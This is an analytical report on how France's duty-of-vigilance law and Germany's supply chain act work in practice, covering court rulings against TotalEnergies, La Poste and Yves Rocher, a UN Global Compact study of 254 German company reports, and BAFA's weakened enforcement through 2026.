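In 2019, French and Ugandan groups gave the company notice over the Tilenga oil project in Uganda and the associated East African Crude Oil Pipeline (EACOP), which runs through Tanzania. They accused it of failing to protect local communities and the environment, and asked for an order in summary proceedings. In February 2023 the Paris court declared the claim inadmissible because it found that the groups' complaints at the hearing differed substantially from those in their notice. It did not decide whether the plan was adequate.

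This can cause problems for claimants, because a company publishes a new plan every year and cases take several years. If claimants update their complaint to match the latest plan, it may no longer match their formal notice. SUD PTT avoided the problem by sending three notices, and the court then judged a plan that La Poste published ten months after the last of them. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024), a suit against Vigie Groupe, formerly part of the water company Suez, also failed because of the formal notice. As of March 2024, the firm knew of only one claim that a court had admitted, the one against La Poste.

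Campaign groups and several cities had also sued TotalEnergies over climate change in 2020, first in Nanterre, outside Paris. The case moved in February 2022 to the Paris court, which declared it inadmissible in July 2023. The Paris court of appeal reopened it in June 2024. On the same day, it allowed a suit against the electricity company EDF over a wind farm in Mexico to proceed, but kept the one against Vigie Groupe closed. In the climate case, it allowed only cities with a local public interest at stake to take part, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Total lawsuit re climate change France*. Paris remained a claimant alongside four associations.

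The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris ruled on the substance of the case on 25 June 2026, more than six years after the suit began. TotalEnergies' plan covered emissions from its own operations and from the electricity it buys, but not those from customers burning its oil and gas (Scope 3 emissions). The *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* held that climate risks fall under the vigilance law and that Scope 3 emissions belong on the risk map, because a barrel of oil brought to market will inevitably be burned. The court gave the company six months to add these emissions to its map, along with measures to address them.

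As in the La Poste case, the court would not choose the measures. The claimants had asked it to order steps towards carbon neutrality by 2050, and it answered that setting a target was not its job. According to the law firm Debevoise, in *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), the judges saw this as a matter for the company's self-regulation, in consultation with stakeholders. They will still check the new measures once TotalEnergies has completed its plan, and they postponed a decision on a separate civil code claim for the prevention of ecological damage. Notre Affaire à Tous (2026), one of the associations that sued, thinks this leaves room for the court to impose specific measures later.

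TotalEnergies announced an appeal on 27 July 2026. TotalEnergies (2026) argues that climate change is outside the law's scope, as the public prosecutor also argued, and that a company cannot control whether a motorist drives a petrol car. The appeal does not suspend the order, so the company must complete its plan by late December 2026. The case returns to the Paris court on 21 January 2027.

In its first response to the judgment, in June, TotalEnergies said it would supplement the plan partly by drawing on its existing sustainability report, which describes its sales of electricity and biofuels and its target for making the energy it sells less carbon-intensive. If it does no more than this, the order will only have added material to the plan that the company had already published. The court could still find those measures inadequate, so the January hearing will be the first real test of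 how closely French judges examine a company's measures against a risk it has been ordered to identify.

The Uganda dispute continues as a suit for damages. In June 2023, 26 members of affected communities, a human rights defender and five French and Ugandan organisations sued over losses that include land and access to food. TotalEnergies denies the claims. In September 2025 the court ordered it to hand over documents that the claimants consider essential evidence, as the campaign group Les Amis de la Terre reported in *Victory! French court orders disclosure of evidence in Total Uganda case* (2025). Disclosure matters in a damages suit because the proof that a company knew of a danger and could have prevented it is usually in its own files.

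Several members of the affected communities testified that they had faced intimidation, threats and arrest after criticising TotalEnergies in public or joining the legal action, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TotalEnergies lawsuit re reparations of damages caused by Tilenga and EACOP projects*. Enforcement that depends on victims will tend to be weakest where it is dangerous for them to speak up.

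### The first damages: Yves Rocher

In 2018 a Turkish subsidiary of the French cosmetics group Yves Rocher dismissed 132 workers who had joined the Petrol-İş union. The parent company sent auditors and then intervened, and most of the dismissed workers accepted a settlement in 2019. In April 2020 Petrol-İş and two French associations, Sherpa and ActionAid, sent the parent company a formal notice. They sued in March 2022, and 81 former workers eventually took part.

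The claimants had originally also asked the court to make the company complete its plan. After the group sold its Turkish subsidiaries in 2024, they dropped that demand and pursued only compensation. A company can therefore avoid an order about a business by selling it, but it remains liable for earlier harm.

The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, in its *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l’affaire dite « Yves Rocher »*, applied French law rather than Turkish law, under which the company said the claims were too late. It then excluded the 72 claimants who had accepted the settlement, leaving nine workers, the union and the associations.

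The company's plans for 2017 and 2018 had analysed risks among its suppliers but none among its own subsidiaries. The court found that the nine had lost their jobs because they belonged to the union, and that the company already had enough information to see the danger to union rights. It held that the company could have prevented the harm by taking that danger into account. The company's defence supported this conclusion, because by stressing how quickly it had reacted with an action plan in June 2018, it had acknowledged that it had the power and the means to intervene.

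The court awarded the nine workers 8,000 euros in total, or under 900 euros each if shared equally. The union received 40,000 euros, and the associations received the symbolic euro they had asked for. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), called the compensation "very limited". The judgment was still open to appeal in March 2026. It matters mainly for its reasoning on causation, because the court inferred that a better risk map would have led the company to act in time. That inference was easier than it will be in most cases because the parent company controlled the factory. It would be much harder to draw about a supplier's supplier.

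### How many cases there have been

A formal notice is a private letter, so nobody knows how many companies have received one. Lawsuits are easier to follow. The main ones to have produced rulings are these:

| Case | Began | Rulings | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Poste, working conditions | Notice, July 2020 | Order to complete the plan, December 2023 | Upheld on appeal, June 2025 |
| TotalEnergies, climate | Suit, 2020 | Inadmissible, July 2023; reopened, June 2024; order to complete the plan, June 2026 | Appeal announced, July 2026; new plan due late December 2026 |
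| TotalEnergies, Uganda (order) | Notice, 2019 | Inadmissible, February 2023 | Damages suit followed |
| TotalEnergies, Uganda (damages) | Suit, June 2023 | Disclosure of documents, September 2025 | No ruling on liability at that date |
| Yves Rocher, union rights | Notice, April 2020 | Damages, March 2026 | Open to appeal, March 2026 |
| EDF, Mexican wind farm | Suit before 2024 | Admissible on appeal, June 2024 | Free to proceed |
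| Vigie Groupe (formerly Suez) | Suit before 2024 | Inadmissible | Upheld on appeal, June 2024 |

By December 2026, more than nine years after the law took effect, these suits had led to two orders to complete a plan and one award of damages. Campaigners believe the law covers several hundred companies, so the chance that any one of them will lose in court in a given year is very small. Companies may still take notice of a ruling against another company, and a formal notice can have an effect even if the dispute never reaches a judge.

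### Do lawsuits improve plans?

Campaigners and some lawyers expect litigation to make plans more precise, while many companies believe that it makes a general plan the safest one.

The rulings give the companies some support. According to Debevoise, the Paris court relied on TotalEnergies' own disclosures to find that the company could manage its customers' emissions. Debevoise advises companies to keep their vigilance plans, sustainability reports and public climate commitments consistent. A cautious company could do that by promising less in all of them. La Poste avoided an order on implementation partly because it had reported so little.

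But all three companies lost because of omissions from their plans. La Poste had not identified or ranked its specific risks, Yves Rocher had left out its subsidiaries, and TotalEnergies had left out Scope 3 emissions. Leaving the risk off its risk map did not protect Yves Rocher from liability either, since the court considered what the company knew as well as what it had published. After these judgments, a lawyer could hardly advise a client that a vague plan is the safe choice. Companies must now weigh the risk of disclosure against the risk of omission.

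Omissions have cost companies little, however. La Poste paid the union 10,000 euros in legal costs over two rounds of litigation and never faced a daily penalty. Damages against Yves Rocher totalled about 48,000 euros. For groups of this size, their own legal fees and the bad publicity probably matter more, and neither depends much on whether workers are safer.

Pressure does seem to move companies to write something. Yves Rocher published a vigilance plan in July 2020, three months after receiving formal notice, according to the case record *France – Yves Rocher SA*. Morgan Lewis reports that mediation in the EDF dispute was meant to let the company's renewable energy arm adapt its plan. La Poste's promised question about work permits went a little further, because it would change what the company asks of its subcontractors.

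It is much less clear that other companies have learned from these cases. The plans that FIR, the investors' association, scored for its prize all appeared after the first La Poste judgment. The improvement it found in risk maps may be due more to European reporting rules than to the ruling. Those rules are less likely to have affected alert mechanisms, and the score for these fell slightly, even though the court had just told La Poste to work on its alert mechanism with the unions.

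## What 254 German company reports show

French reviewers and judges work from plans that each company writes in its own way. Germany's supply chain act describes the duties in more detail, and companies have reported on them through a standard questionnaire from the supervising agency, BAFA. Researchers have used these reports to compare 254 companies on the same points. Because the companies wrote the reports themselves, the comparison is more reliable about what they chose to report than about what happened to workers.

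### The duties in the German act

The act divides due diligence into six duties:

1. Risk management. The company assigns responsibility for human rights, usually to a human rights officer, and provides enough resources and a line of reporting to senior management.
2. Risk analysis. At least once a year, and again when circumstances change, the company looks for risks in its own operations and at its direct suppliers. It ranks them by severity and likelihood.
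3. Prevention. The company adopts a policy statement and takes measures that fit the risks it found. In its own operations these include training, controls and suitable purchasing practices. It also gets contractual assurances from direct suppliers, trains them and checks on them.
4. Remedy. If the company finds a violation, it acts immediately to end or reduce it. If a direct supplier cannot end the violation soon, the company draws up a plan with a timetable.
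5. Complaints procedure. Workers, suppliers' workers and other affected people can report a danger or a violation. The rules must be public, and the people who handle complaints must be impartial, keep them confidential and protect complainants from reprisals.
6. Reporting. The company keeps records and publishes a yearly report on the risks and violations it found, what it did about them and how well it thinks this worked.

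Each year the company must also review whether its preventive measures and its complaints procedure are effective.

Like the French duties, these duties require companies to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. If a fire kills workers at a supplier's factory, the fire alone does not mean the German buyer has broken the act. The buyer has broken it if it never considered fire safety there, or if it knew that the exits were locked and did nothing. The effort also has to be proportionate. A carmaker that buys most of a factory's output has more influence over that factory than a hospital has over one that sells it a few boxes of gloves, so the carmaker has to do more.

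The act covers suppliers further up the chain, with whom the company has no contract, only when the company has "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation, meaning verifiable indications. The company must then analyse the risk at once and act on it. The chemicals group BASF, for example, learned of degrading conditions and underage labour at two seed farms in Uruguaiana, Brazil. It contacted the authorities and investigated on site. Work stopped immediately, and BASF's contract with one of the farms ended.

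This trigger gives companies an incentive not to investigate their distant suppliers. Child labour and forced labour are most common in mines, farms and workshops several steps up the supply chain from the German buyer, and a company that never checks there is less likely to learn anything that would oblige it to act.

### How the researchers scored the reports

UN Global Compact Network Germany is the national branch of a United Nations initiative for responsible business. About 1,150 of its roughly 1,200 participants are companies. On 2 June 2026 the Network published *Due Diligence Performance in German Business*, a study whose five main parts cover governance, risk analysis, prevention, remediation and grievance mechanisms. It also offers the data online as the *Corporate Due Diligence Monitor*.

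The researchers collected reports for 2023 or 2024 from 254 companies with at least 3,000 employees, out of about 900 that the act covered in its first year. They drew up a list of 166 items and recorded which ones each report contained. Software, including a language model, searched for the relevant passages, and people reviewed the results.

Of the 166 items, 141 are practices, such as having a code of conduct for suppliers. The other 25 are effectiveness indicators, such as tracking whether violations recur after the company deals with them. A company's practice score is the percentage of practices that the researchers found in its report, and its effectiveness score is the same percentage for the indicators. Each part of the study uses only the items on its subject.

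| Subject | Average practice score | Average effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 79.1% (30 practices) | 21.0% (4 indicators) |
| Prevention | 51.3% (44 practices) | 24.5% (5 indicators) |
| Remedy | 42.4% (25 practices) | 29.7% (4 indicators) |
| Complaints | 79.3% (19 practices) | 24.3% (5 indicators) |

The name "effectiveness score" is misleading. A company earns the point by reporting that it tracks repeat violations, even if those violations doubled that year. The score therefore reflects how many companies report checking their results, not how safe workers are.

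The size of the gap also depends on which indicators the researchers chose. Averaging all 25 gives 30.7 percent, which would narrow the risk analysis gap from 58 points to about 48. Much of that difference comes from a few easily met indicators, such as whether the company reviews its system at all, which 96.5 percent do.

Across all items, 74 companies scored at least 70 percent on practices and at least 40 percent on effectiveness, which puts them in the study's top group. Another 31 met only the practice threshold, seven met only the effectiveness threshold, and 142, more than half, met neither. The researchers set these thresholds themselves, and the act contains nothing like them.

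### Procedures and the people they concern

All 254 companies appointed a human rights officer, and 99.2 percent trained staff, but only five (2.0 percent) measured whether the training had changed how employees behave. According to UN Global Compact Network Germany, 68.1 percent tested whether their controls worked as intended, and 31.5 percent checked whether staff had received or understood the human rights policy.

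Of the companies, 99.2 percent carried out a risk analysis and 92.5 percent ranked the risks they found, but only 47.2 percent took input from potentially affected people. Even fewer, 45.3 percent, consulted worker representatives, although German companies usually have a works council.

The 47.2 percent figure may be generous. The study's model example is Deutsche Post, which surveys its own employees every year and asks suppliers' workers for their views during audits. But under this definition, a company that had heard only from its own staff could also count, even though it would have learned little about the people in its supply chain who face the most serious dangers.

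Most companies start by using country and industry ratings to decide which suppliers need a closer look. The telecoms company freenet flagged a supplier if it was based outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and sold goods from one of 29 high-risk industries. The buying department then judged whether it knew of any specific risks or violations at those suppliers. This method sorts a long list with little effort, but it would miss an exploited farm worker in Italy, an OECD member. It also relies on buyers to report trouble at suppliers they chose themselves.

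The companies' analyses rarely go beyond what the act requires. About 43 percent of companies included indirect suppliers, and 38.6 percent carried out an extra analysis when circumstances changed. UN Global Compact Network Germany cites the engineering company Jenoptik as a good example because it reviewed its suppliers in Israel after the conflict in the Middle East escalated.

### Complaints procedures

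All 254 companies have a complaints procedure, and nearly all promise confidentiality and protection from reprisals, but only 15.7 percent document that affected people trust the procedure. Trust matters because a seamstress who expects to lose her job for complaining will not call the hotline, however well it works.

Even this small group may not have asked suppliers' workers. *Grievance Mechanism* gives the example of Mercedes-Benz, which surveys its employees worldwide every two years about whether they know and trust its reporting office. The survey does not include its suppliers' workers.

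Of the companies, 54.3 percent report responding to complaints within a reasonable time, and 63.0 percent tell the complainant the outcome. Only 62.6 percent offer the complaints procedure in languages that the affected workers understand. About 30 percent do not document the complaints they receive, although the act requires it.

UN Global Compact Network Germany concludes that companies have completed the formal steps of the complaints duty, but that current evidence suggests they have not made the procedure work. It argues that a duty of effort still requires a working procedure, and that low scores for response times and trust therefore show that companies are failing to meet the act's own standard.

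The legal point is persuasive, but the scores cannot prove the failure. Several indicators depend on someone having complained, as the study acknowledges in its notes on method. A company that received no complaints has no response times to report. It might have a good record, or people might not know that its hotline exists. Only about a fifth of companies measure whether people know about their complaints procedure.

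### Purchasing

Nearly all companies tell suppliers what they expect. About 96 percent get contractual assurances from direct suppliers, and about 90 percent have a supplier code of conduct. Fewer audit direct suppliers (74.4 percent) or run programmes that help suppliers improve (28.0 percent).

UN Global Compact Network Germany also examined companies' own purchasing practices. On average, companies reported 14.5 percent of the fourteen practices in the study, and one practice accounts for much of that average.

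| Purchasing practice | Companies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Uses its buying power to make suppliers comply | 81.1% |
| Offers long-term contracts | 24.4% |
| Sets prices and payment terms that let suppliers comply | 18.5% |
| Sets delivery times that suppliers can meet without harm | 14.6% |
| Manages order volumes to avoid pressure | 11.0% |
| Shares demand forecasts early | 3.1% |
| Keeps stock to avoid rush orders | 0.8% |

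Without the first row, the average for the other thirteen practices falls to about 9 percent. Most companies are therefore willing to threaten a supplier with lost orders, but few report changing their own prices, deadlines or contracts. The Network attributes this to cost. Codes and controls let a company buy as before, while fair prices and long contracts limit what it can pay and when it can leave a supplier.

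A few companies did report changes of this kind. Heidelberg Materials, a cement company, considers local minimum wages when it calculates what a transport contract should cost. The retailer Otto had extended its payment terms, which can leave suppliers in Bangladesh short of cash. It now lets them get their money early from a financial institution, which eases the problem, but they have to pay interest at a reduced rate.

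Despite the low figures, the other companies may treat their suppliers well. A hospital may pay its bills on time without considering this a human rights measure, and the Network notes that not every practice suits every company. But changes to prices and deadlines are among the clearest signs that a risk analysis has affected a decision, and companies had good reason to report them to BAFA.

### Violations and remedies

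Every company reported having procedures for finding violations in its own operations, and 99.6 percent reported having them for direct suppliers. Only 74 companies, or 29 percent, reported finding a violation. UN Global Compact Network Germany suggests that the others may have few problems, may prevent them well or may not look hard enough, but it isn't possible to tell which from the reports. It is hard to believe that companies this large, with long supply chains, went a year without a violation. They also have a reason not to look too closely, because they have a duty to act on any violation they find.

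The researchers counted 99 companies as actively remedying violations, though only 74 reported a violation, because they also counted evidence from the companies' descriptions of what they did. Of the 99, about 60 percent consulted the people harmed when designing the remedy. Companies were more likely to record that a supplier had completed the agreed steps than to check whether the violation had ended, which 33 percent did. A supplier can complete those steps without ending the violation, for example by installing a new time clock while its workers continue to do unpaid overtime after they clock out.

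Only 31.6 percent of the companies that remedied violations in their own operations set a deadline, compared with 47.1 percent of those that remedied violations at direct suppliers.

### Does consulting workers improve risk analysis?

The study found that companies that consulted worker representatives were much more likely to check whether violations had occurred where their risk analysis predicted them. Of the 115 companies that consulted representatives, 67 (58.3 percent) made such checks, compared with six (4.3 percent) of the 139 that did not consult them. The online fashion retailer Zalando does this check every quarter by comparing its preventive measures with the areas where proven violations arose.

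UN Global Compact Network Germany calls participation "the line between a risk analysis that works and one that does not". Participation might help because a union representative who knows about last month's accidents at a site will notice if the company has rated that site safe, and can press for a correction.

But the figures do not show that consultation caused the checking, because some companies disclose more than others. If two companies both consult their works council and check their predictions, but one describes this in a long report and the other submits brief answers that mention neither, the researchers would record both practices for the first company and none for the second. Consultation would then appear to go with checking because the record of each depends on how much the company wrote.

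Company size and resources could have the same effect. Average scores for both practices and effectiveness rise with the number of employees, and a company with a large human rights department has the staff to consult people and check its predictions. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if a company discovers that its predictions were wrong and starts asking workers what it missed.

The study also found that 57.1 percent of companies that analysed risks along their whole value chain, from raw material to final use, checked their predictions, against 3.7 percent of the rest. That gap is nearly the same as the one for consultation, although a company can trace cobalt to a refinery without consulting any workers. If consultation were the main cause of checking, its gap should be clearly larger than the one for tracing. The similarity makes it more likely that a common cause explains both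 consultation and checking.

The Network also points out that none of the ten practices most closely linked to checking is a basic method of risk analysis. This is largely because almost every company uses the basic methods, so they can't distinguish the companies that check from those that don't.

On remedy, the study reports that companies that consulted the people harmed were 3.62 times as likely as average to check whether the violation had ended. That average covers all 254 companies, including many that had no violation to remedy. Half of the companies that consulted made the check, compared with a third of all 99 active companies, so the fairer ratio is about 1.5. The check was still much more common among companies that consulted (roughly 30 of 60) than among those that did not (three of 39), but this gap could have the same causes as the gap in risk analysis.

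Other parts of the study make more cautious claims than *Risk Analysis*. *Prevention* calls the links it finds between practices "association, not causation", and *Remediation* lists the maturity of a company's programme and its willingness to disclose as possible explanations. Following the same companies for several years would give better evidence, because it would show whether those that start consulting workers go on to find more violations and then have fewer injuries. Until then, the result is most useful as a warning sign. Companies that report no consultation with worker representatives hardly ever report checking their predictions, so an inspector with little time could start with them.

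### How far to trust the figures

Nobody verified the reports before the researchers scored them, and the sample is not random. Companies that filed early tend to be larger and have more developed systems, so the average company under the act probably does worse than these 254.

Recording a practice only as present or absent also hides large differences. IKEA's German company reported more than 1,000 checks at indirect suppliers in one financial year, but it gets the same point for engaging with indirect suppliers as a company that made one visit. Some practices overlap as well. The study counts doing a risk analysis, covering the company's own operations and covering its direct suppliers as three practices, but all three come from one question in the questionnaire.

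The study's examples suggest the scoring was sometimes generous. It credits Bayer with managing its stocks so that rush orders do not put pressure on suppliers' workers, but the passage it quotes from Bayer's report is about forecasting demand and distributing products, and does not mention workers. One sentence from Heidelberg Materials about interviewing employees and union representatives is the example for two practices, one in risk analysis and one in remedy.

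The study also contains at least one clear error. According to its summary of a report by the steel group Thyssenkrupp, the company ended its relationships with eight suppliers. But according to the passage quoted below that summary, the eight suppliers had failed to carry out the agreed measures, so the violations continued.

Scores are lower when companies do something without mentioning it, and higher when the wording is vague or the scoring is generous. Differences of a few points between practices therefore mean little. A few scoring errors could not explain the large contrasts, such as 99.2 percent against 2.0 percent for training. These contrasts also run against the interests of an organisation whose participants are mostly companies.

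The questionnaire may explain part of the contrast. A company has to say whether it did a risk analysis, but it may not volunteer that it surveyed staff six months after a training course. Still, the act requires a yearly review of whether preventive measures work, and a company that did this review properly would have had results to report.

### Why German reports are easier to scrutinise

The questionnaire makes German reports repetitive but also useful to outsiders. *Mandatory human rights due diligence and corporate disclosure*, an article comparing reports by 30 leading companies under the French, German and Norwegian laws, finds that only the German reporting rules are detailed and specific enough to potentially improve accountability. The article treats detailed reporting as central to whether such laws work, because lawsuits and complaints expose only a tiny share of the companies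 covered, and outsiders depend on the rest to disclose what they do.

German companies report on a questionnaire whether they found any violations, so researchers could establish that 74 of 254 had. Reviewers of French plans have no comparable figure, because a French company can describe its risks at length without disclosing whether anyone was harmed.

Reports in all three countries had weaknesses that a better form alone would not fix. The article criticises companies for relying on audits, surveys and software to investigate. The German figures fit this criticism, since 96.1 percent of companies screen for risks from a desk and 82.7 percent ask suppliers to assess themselves, while fewer than half take input from affected people. The article also objects to the term "human rights risk", which companies interpret so loosely that they can write about risks without disclosing any actual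 harm. Finally, it criticises complaints procedures as fundamentally flawed, both in how they handle complaints and in what complainants get from them.

The article cites a review of American disclosure rules, covering subjects from loans to food labels, that concluded mandated disclosure "rarely succeeds". Companies resist revealing what hurts them, readers struggle to compare what they do reveal, and regulators often lack the power to act on it. A detailed questionnaire makes disclosures easier to compare but does little about the other two problems.

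The article therefore recommends that future laws ask companies about actual effects on people and let authorities and outsiders follow up on the answers. The current German law may not last long, because the government that took office in 2025 announced it would replace the act with rules under the EU due diligence directive. In the reports collected so far, 180 companies disclosed no violation, but finding out how many of them had none would require visiting their sites and suppliers.

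## How Germany's supply chain law was supervised

BAFA can make at least some of those visits, because its officials may enter the premises of companies covered by the act, though they have no authority inside a supplier's factory abroad. By the autumn of 2025, almost three years after the act took effect, they had never used this power. The federal government disclosed this in Bundesregierung (2025), its answer to 82 written questions from the Left party in the Bundestag, the German parliament. Such answers contain detailed figures on how BAFA has used its powers.

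### BAFA's powers

BAFA can check a company on its own initiative, either after selecting it by risk or after receiving a tip. It must also consider a formal complaint from anyone who gives solid grounds for believing that a company's breach of the act has violated their rights or is about to. During a check, it can demand documents and summon people. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to draw up a plan or take a particular step, and impose penalty payments until the company complies. The act also makes it responsible for reviewing companies' yearly reports.

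If a company with more than 400 million euros in yearly turnover fails to remedy a violation, BAFA can fine it up to 2 percent of that turnover, which would be a billion euros for a group with sales of 50 billion. Lower limits apply to other breaches, such as a missing risk analysis. A company can also lose access to public contracts (Bundesregierung, 2024). The act allows an exclusion of up to three years, but only after a fine of at least 175,000 euros, so no company can be excluded under the act unless BAFA imposes fines.

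A breach of the German act does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. France relies on private lawsuits, but enforcement of the German act depends almost entirely on BAFA, which takes instructions from the economics ministry. The economics ministry needs the labour ministry's agreement to issue those instructions.

### What BAFA checked

The figures are BAFA's own, as reported in the government's answers. The 2026 figures are in the Bundesregierung's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), a July reply to the Greens about BAFA's staffing.

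| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-September | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks begun on BAFA's own initiative | 492 | 851 | 468 | 13 (January to May) |
| Formal complaints received | 58 | 130 | 94 | 137 (to 25 June) |
| Tips received | 4 | 155 | 116 | no figure |
| Orders issued | 0 | 0 | 1 | no figure |

BAFA began the 1,811 checks counted in the first three columns. In 1,036 of them, or 57 percent, it examined whether the company had made someone responsible for human rights and set up a complaints procedure. In another 238 it examined whether the act applied to the company. A further 367 covered regular risk analyses and policy statements. Only 170 covered what a company had done about a particular incident, including its preventive measures and remedies.

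In 2024 BAFA began 690 of its 851 checks in February, April and June, and only four in March, which suggests that it wrote to many companies at once. This is a sensible way for a new agency to reach thousands of companies, but it favours questions that a company can answer by sending a document.

In its report on 2024, BAFA concluded that companies had implemented the act "(very) well", according to the law firm ADVANT Beiten. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 79 of that year's checks belonged to the series on regular risk analysis and policy statements, which BAFA started in November. Most of the rest concerned the appointment of a responsible person and the complaints procedure. Every company in the UN Global Compact Network Germany's sample had both, though few could show that workers trusted the procedure.

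Companies did worse once the new series of checks was under way. Between January and May 2026, BAFA closed 164 routine checks. It gave the company formal advice in 103 of them and found a violation of the act in 14. Many of the 164 were probably about risk analysis, because BAFA had been opening routine checks on that subject since November 2024. It had planned to open about 1,100 such checks in 2025 but opened only 308.

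### Complaints, orders and fines

BAFA received 557 complaints and tips up to mid-September 2025, of which 76 percent were unrelated to the act's duties or concerned a company the act does not cover. By the end of August 2025, it had decided to investigate 74 complaints and had closed 46 of them. It issued no order, fine or warning in any of them.

The Left party said poor information made it hard to complain. A seamstress may not know which German company buys her work, because companies do not have to disclose their suppliers. She also cannot look up whether the act covers that company. BAFA makes its own assessment of which companies are covered and puts the total at about 5,200, but the government will not publish a list because the act does not provide for one. The government rejected the claim that this shuts victims out, and pointed to leaflets in several languages and to the companies'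 own complaints procedures.

The complaints partly support the Left party. Of the 282 formal complaints, 170 came from people in Germany and 16 from Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia combined. BAFA counted 66 affected people whose complaints fell under the act, and 53 of them had visible help from a union or campaign group. Many of the complaints outside the act may have been ordinary grievances against German employers or shops, which a list would not have prevented. But workers abroad have rarely reached BAFA without an organisation's help.

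BAFA issued only one order up to September 2025, to a transport and logistics company with between 1,000 and 3,000 employees. The order concerned the company's complaints procedure and the person responsible, and the company complied. BAFA also closed 11 proceedings for fines between January and September 2025 and three in the following eight months, but the government did not report how many ended in a fine.

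BAFA may have issued only one order in 1,811 checks because companies corrected faults when asked, which would leave it no reason for an order. This would fit the approach it calls cooperative, which combines support with control. But BAFA may also have been lax and asked mostly for things that companies found easy to supply. Its records do not show which explanation is right, because they include counts of advice and orders but not what companies did differently afterwards.

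### The guidance on questionnaires

BAFA tried to stop companies from complying in the most mechanical way. Many large buyers responded to the act by sending every supplier the same questionnaire. If a machine maker sends one to a local printing firm and a foundry in India, the printing firm spends an afternoon confirming that it employs no children, and the foundry ticks the same box whether or not it employs any. The machine maker learns almost nothing about the foundry.

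In February 2025 BAFA published answers to common questions on the risk-based approach, which the law firm Noerr (2025) announced to its clients. BAFA advised companies against sending every supplier the same questionnaire. A company should first use what it already knows about countries, industries and products to find the suppliers where serious harm is likely, then focus its questions and spending on them. For example, it might send someone to a foundry and leave a printing firm alone.

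An official from BAFA's supply chain division had already told a retail association in November 2024 that small suppliers owed their customers less than many believed (Wilhelm 2024, slides published in *Spotlight*). Suppliers below the act's size threshold have no reporting duty and do not have to help with their customers' reports.

Most companies in the Global Compact sample asked suppliers to assess themselves, but their reports cover years before BAFA published its answers, so it is unclear whether the guidance changed anything. The guidance shows that a supervisor can oppose box-ticking as well as encourage it. BAFA had the authority to tell a company that a thousand returned forms were the wrong result, which a law firm worried about liability may be reluctant to do.

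This work then slowed down. BAFA had planned to publish a guide on remedying violations in December 2025, but in July 2026 the government could not give a date because the ministry had not finished its internal consultations. BAFA also abandoned a risk database it had been developing, citing the cost and administrative effort. In the first half of 2026 it took part in seven events, fewer than in earlier years. It reported receiving fewer invitations, and it could not say much while the law was about to change.

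### The reports BAFA stopped reading

The reporting duty had begun to loosen before the present government took office. The first deadline for companies with a calendar financial year was 30 April 2024. The day before, the two ministries and BAFA changed the official guidance on the deadline, and the trade journal Compliance asked whether they were inviting companies to break the law (*Laden BMWK, BMAS und BAFA zum Rechtsbruch ein?*, 2024). By the end of the month BAFA had 343 reports, although the act had covered about 900 companies in its first year.

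A coalition of the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) took office in 2025. The conservatives had wanted to abolish the act but the SPD had not, so they compromised in their coalition agreement. The reporting duty would end. Until a law implementing the EU due diligence directive replaced the act, penalties would apply only to "massive" human rights violations.

The cabinet approved a bill to this effect on 3 September 2025. On 26 September, before the Bundestag had debated it, the economics ministry, with the labour ministry's agreement, instructed BAFA to stop reviewing reports, expand its communication with companies and impose fines only for serious allegations. The government said it wanted to avoid legal uncertainty during a long legislative process.

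BAFA then closed its online portal for company reports, as it announced on its page *Reporting obligation*. The act still required companies to submit reports, but BAFA no longer accepted them. By then it held 1,437 reports and was not reviewing them. Later studies like the Global Compact Network's will have no new answers to work with.

The restriction on fines may matter more. Fines now apply only to "massive" violations, which the government defines as breaches of due diligence that involve an actual violation of any protected right. A company that has never analysed its risks therefore faces no fine unless BAFA can identify a victim, even though due diligence is meant to prevent harm. The definition also adds to the incentives the act already gave companies not to look for violations.

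### Staff lent to other work

BAFA's supply chain division grew from 22 people in January 2023 to 97 in April 2024. In August 2025, 84 were still working on the act. *Reiche und die Lieferketten*, an investigation by the public broadcaster ZDF, found that only 38 people were working on supply chain control by August 2026, although 83 of the division's 101 posts were filled. Two people were running all eight of its units, and BAFA's vice-president had been standing in as head of the division for more than two years.

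Most of the missing staff were working elsewhere in BAFA. In June 2026, 19 were working on electric car subsidies and 24 on business and energy programmes or in central administration. These assignments were temporary, and the 19 were due back on the day ZDF published its findings, so the number of supply chain staff may have risen since. But ZDF obtained an internal letter in which the economics ministry, led by Katherina Reiche of the CDU, welcomed BAFA's use of supply chain staff in other areas. A BAFA insider told ZDF that the people who had joined because of the subject were leaving.

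The ministry confirmed the staffing figures to ZDF. In its reply to the Greens, the federal government said that BAFA had reassigned the staff on its own responsibility and had only informed the ministry. It also said that BAFA was fully meeting its legal duties, and it denied giving any instruction beyond that of September 2025. These statements are consistent with the letter, since the ministry could have approved of BAFA's decision without ordering it.

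BAFA had already lent out staff in November 2023, under the previous government, when it assigned 34 of the division's 87 people to other work. Nearly all were back by January. The later transfer involved a larger share of the staff and came when new checks had almost stopped. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at the University of Trier, told ZDF that staffing becomes a problem for the rule of law when an agency can no longer ensure that a law is enforced. In its bill, the government assumes that BAFA will need as many people as before.

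### From 5,200 companies to about 150

The Bundestag held the first reading of the bill on 16 January 2026. The subtitle of the labour ministry's draft, BMAS's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025), describes it as relief for companies. The government says the bill changes neither the due diligence duties nor BAFA's powers to check them. ZDF reported in August 2026 that the Bundestag had still not voted, and no vote had come to light by October. The 2023 act therefore appears to have remained in force in December 2026, including the reporting duty that BAFA no longer enforces.

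By then the coalition had agreed on a larger cut. On 1 July 2026 it decided to adopt the EU due diligence directive without adding to it. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026), in the newspaper taz, reported that the law would then cover about 150 companies. ZDF reported that the coalition meant to act in the autumn of 2026.

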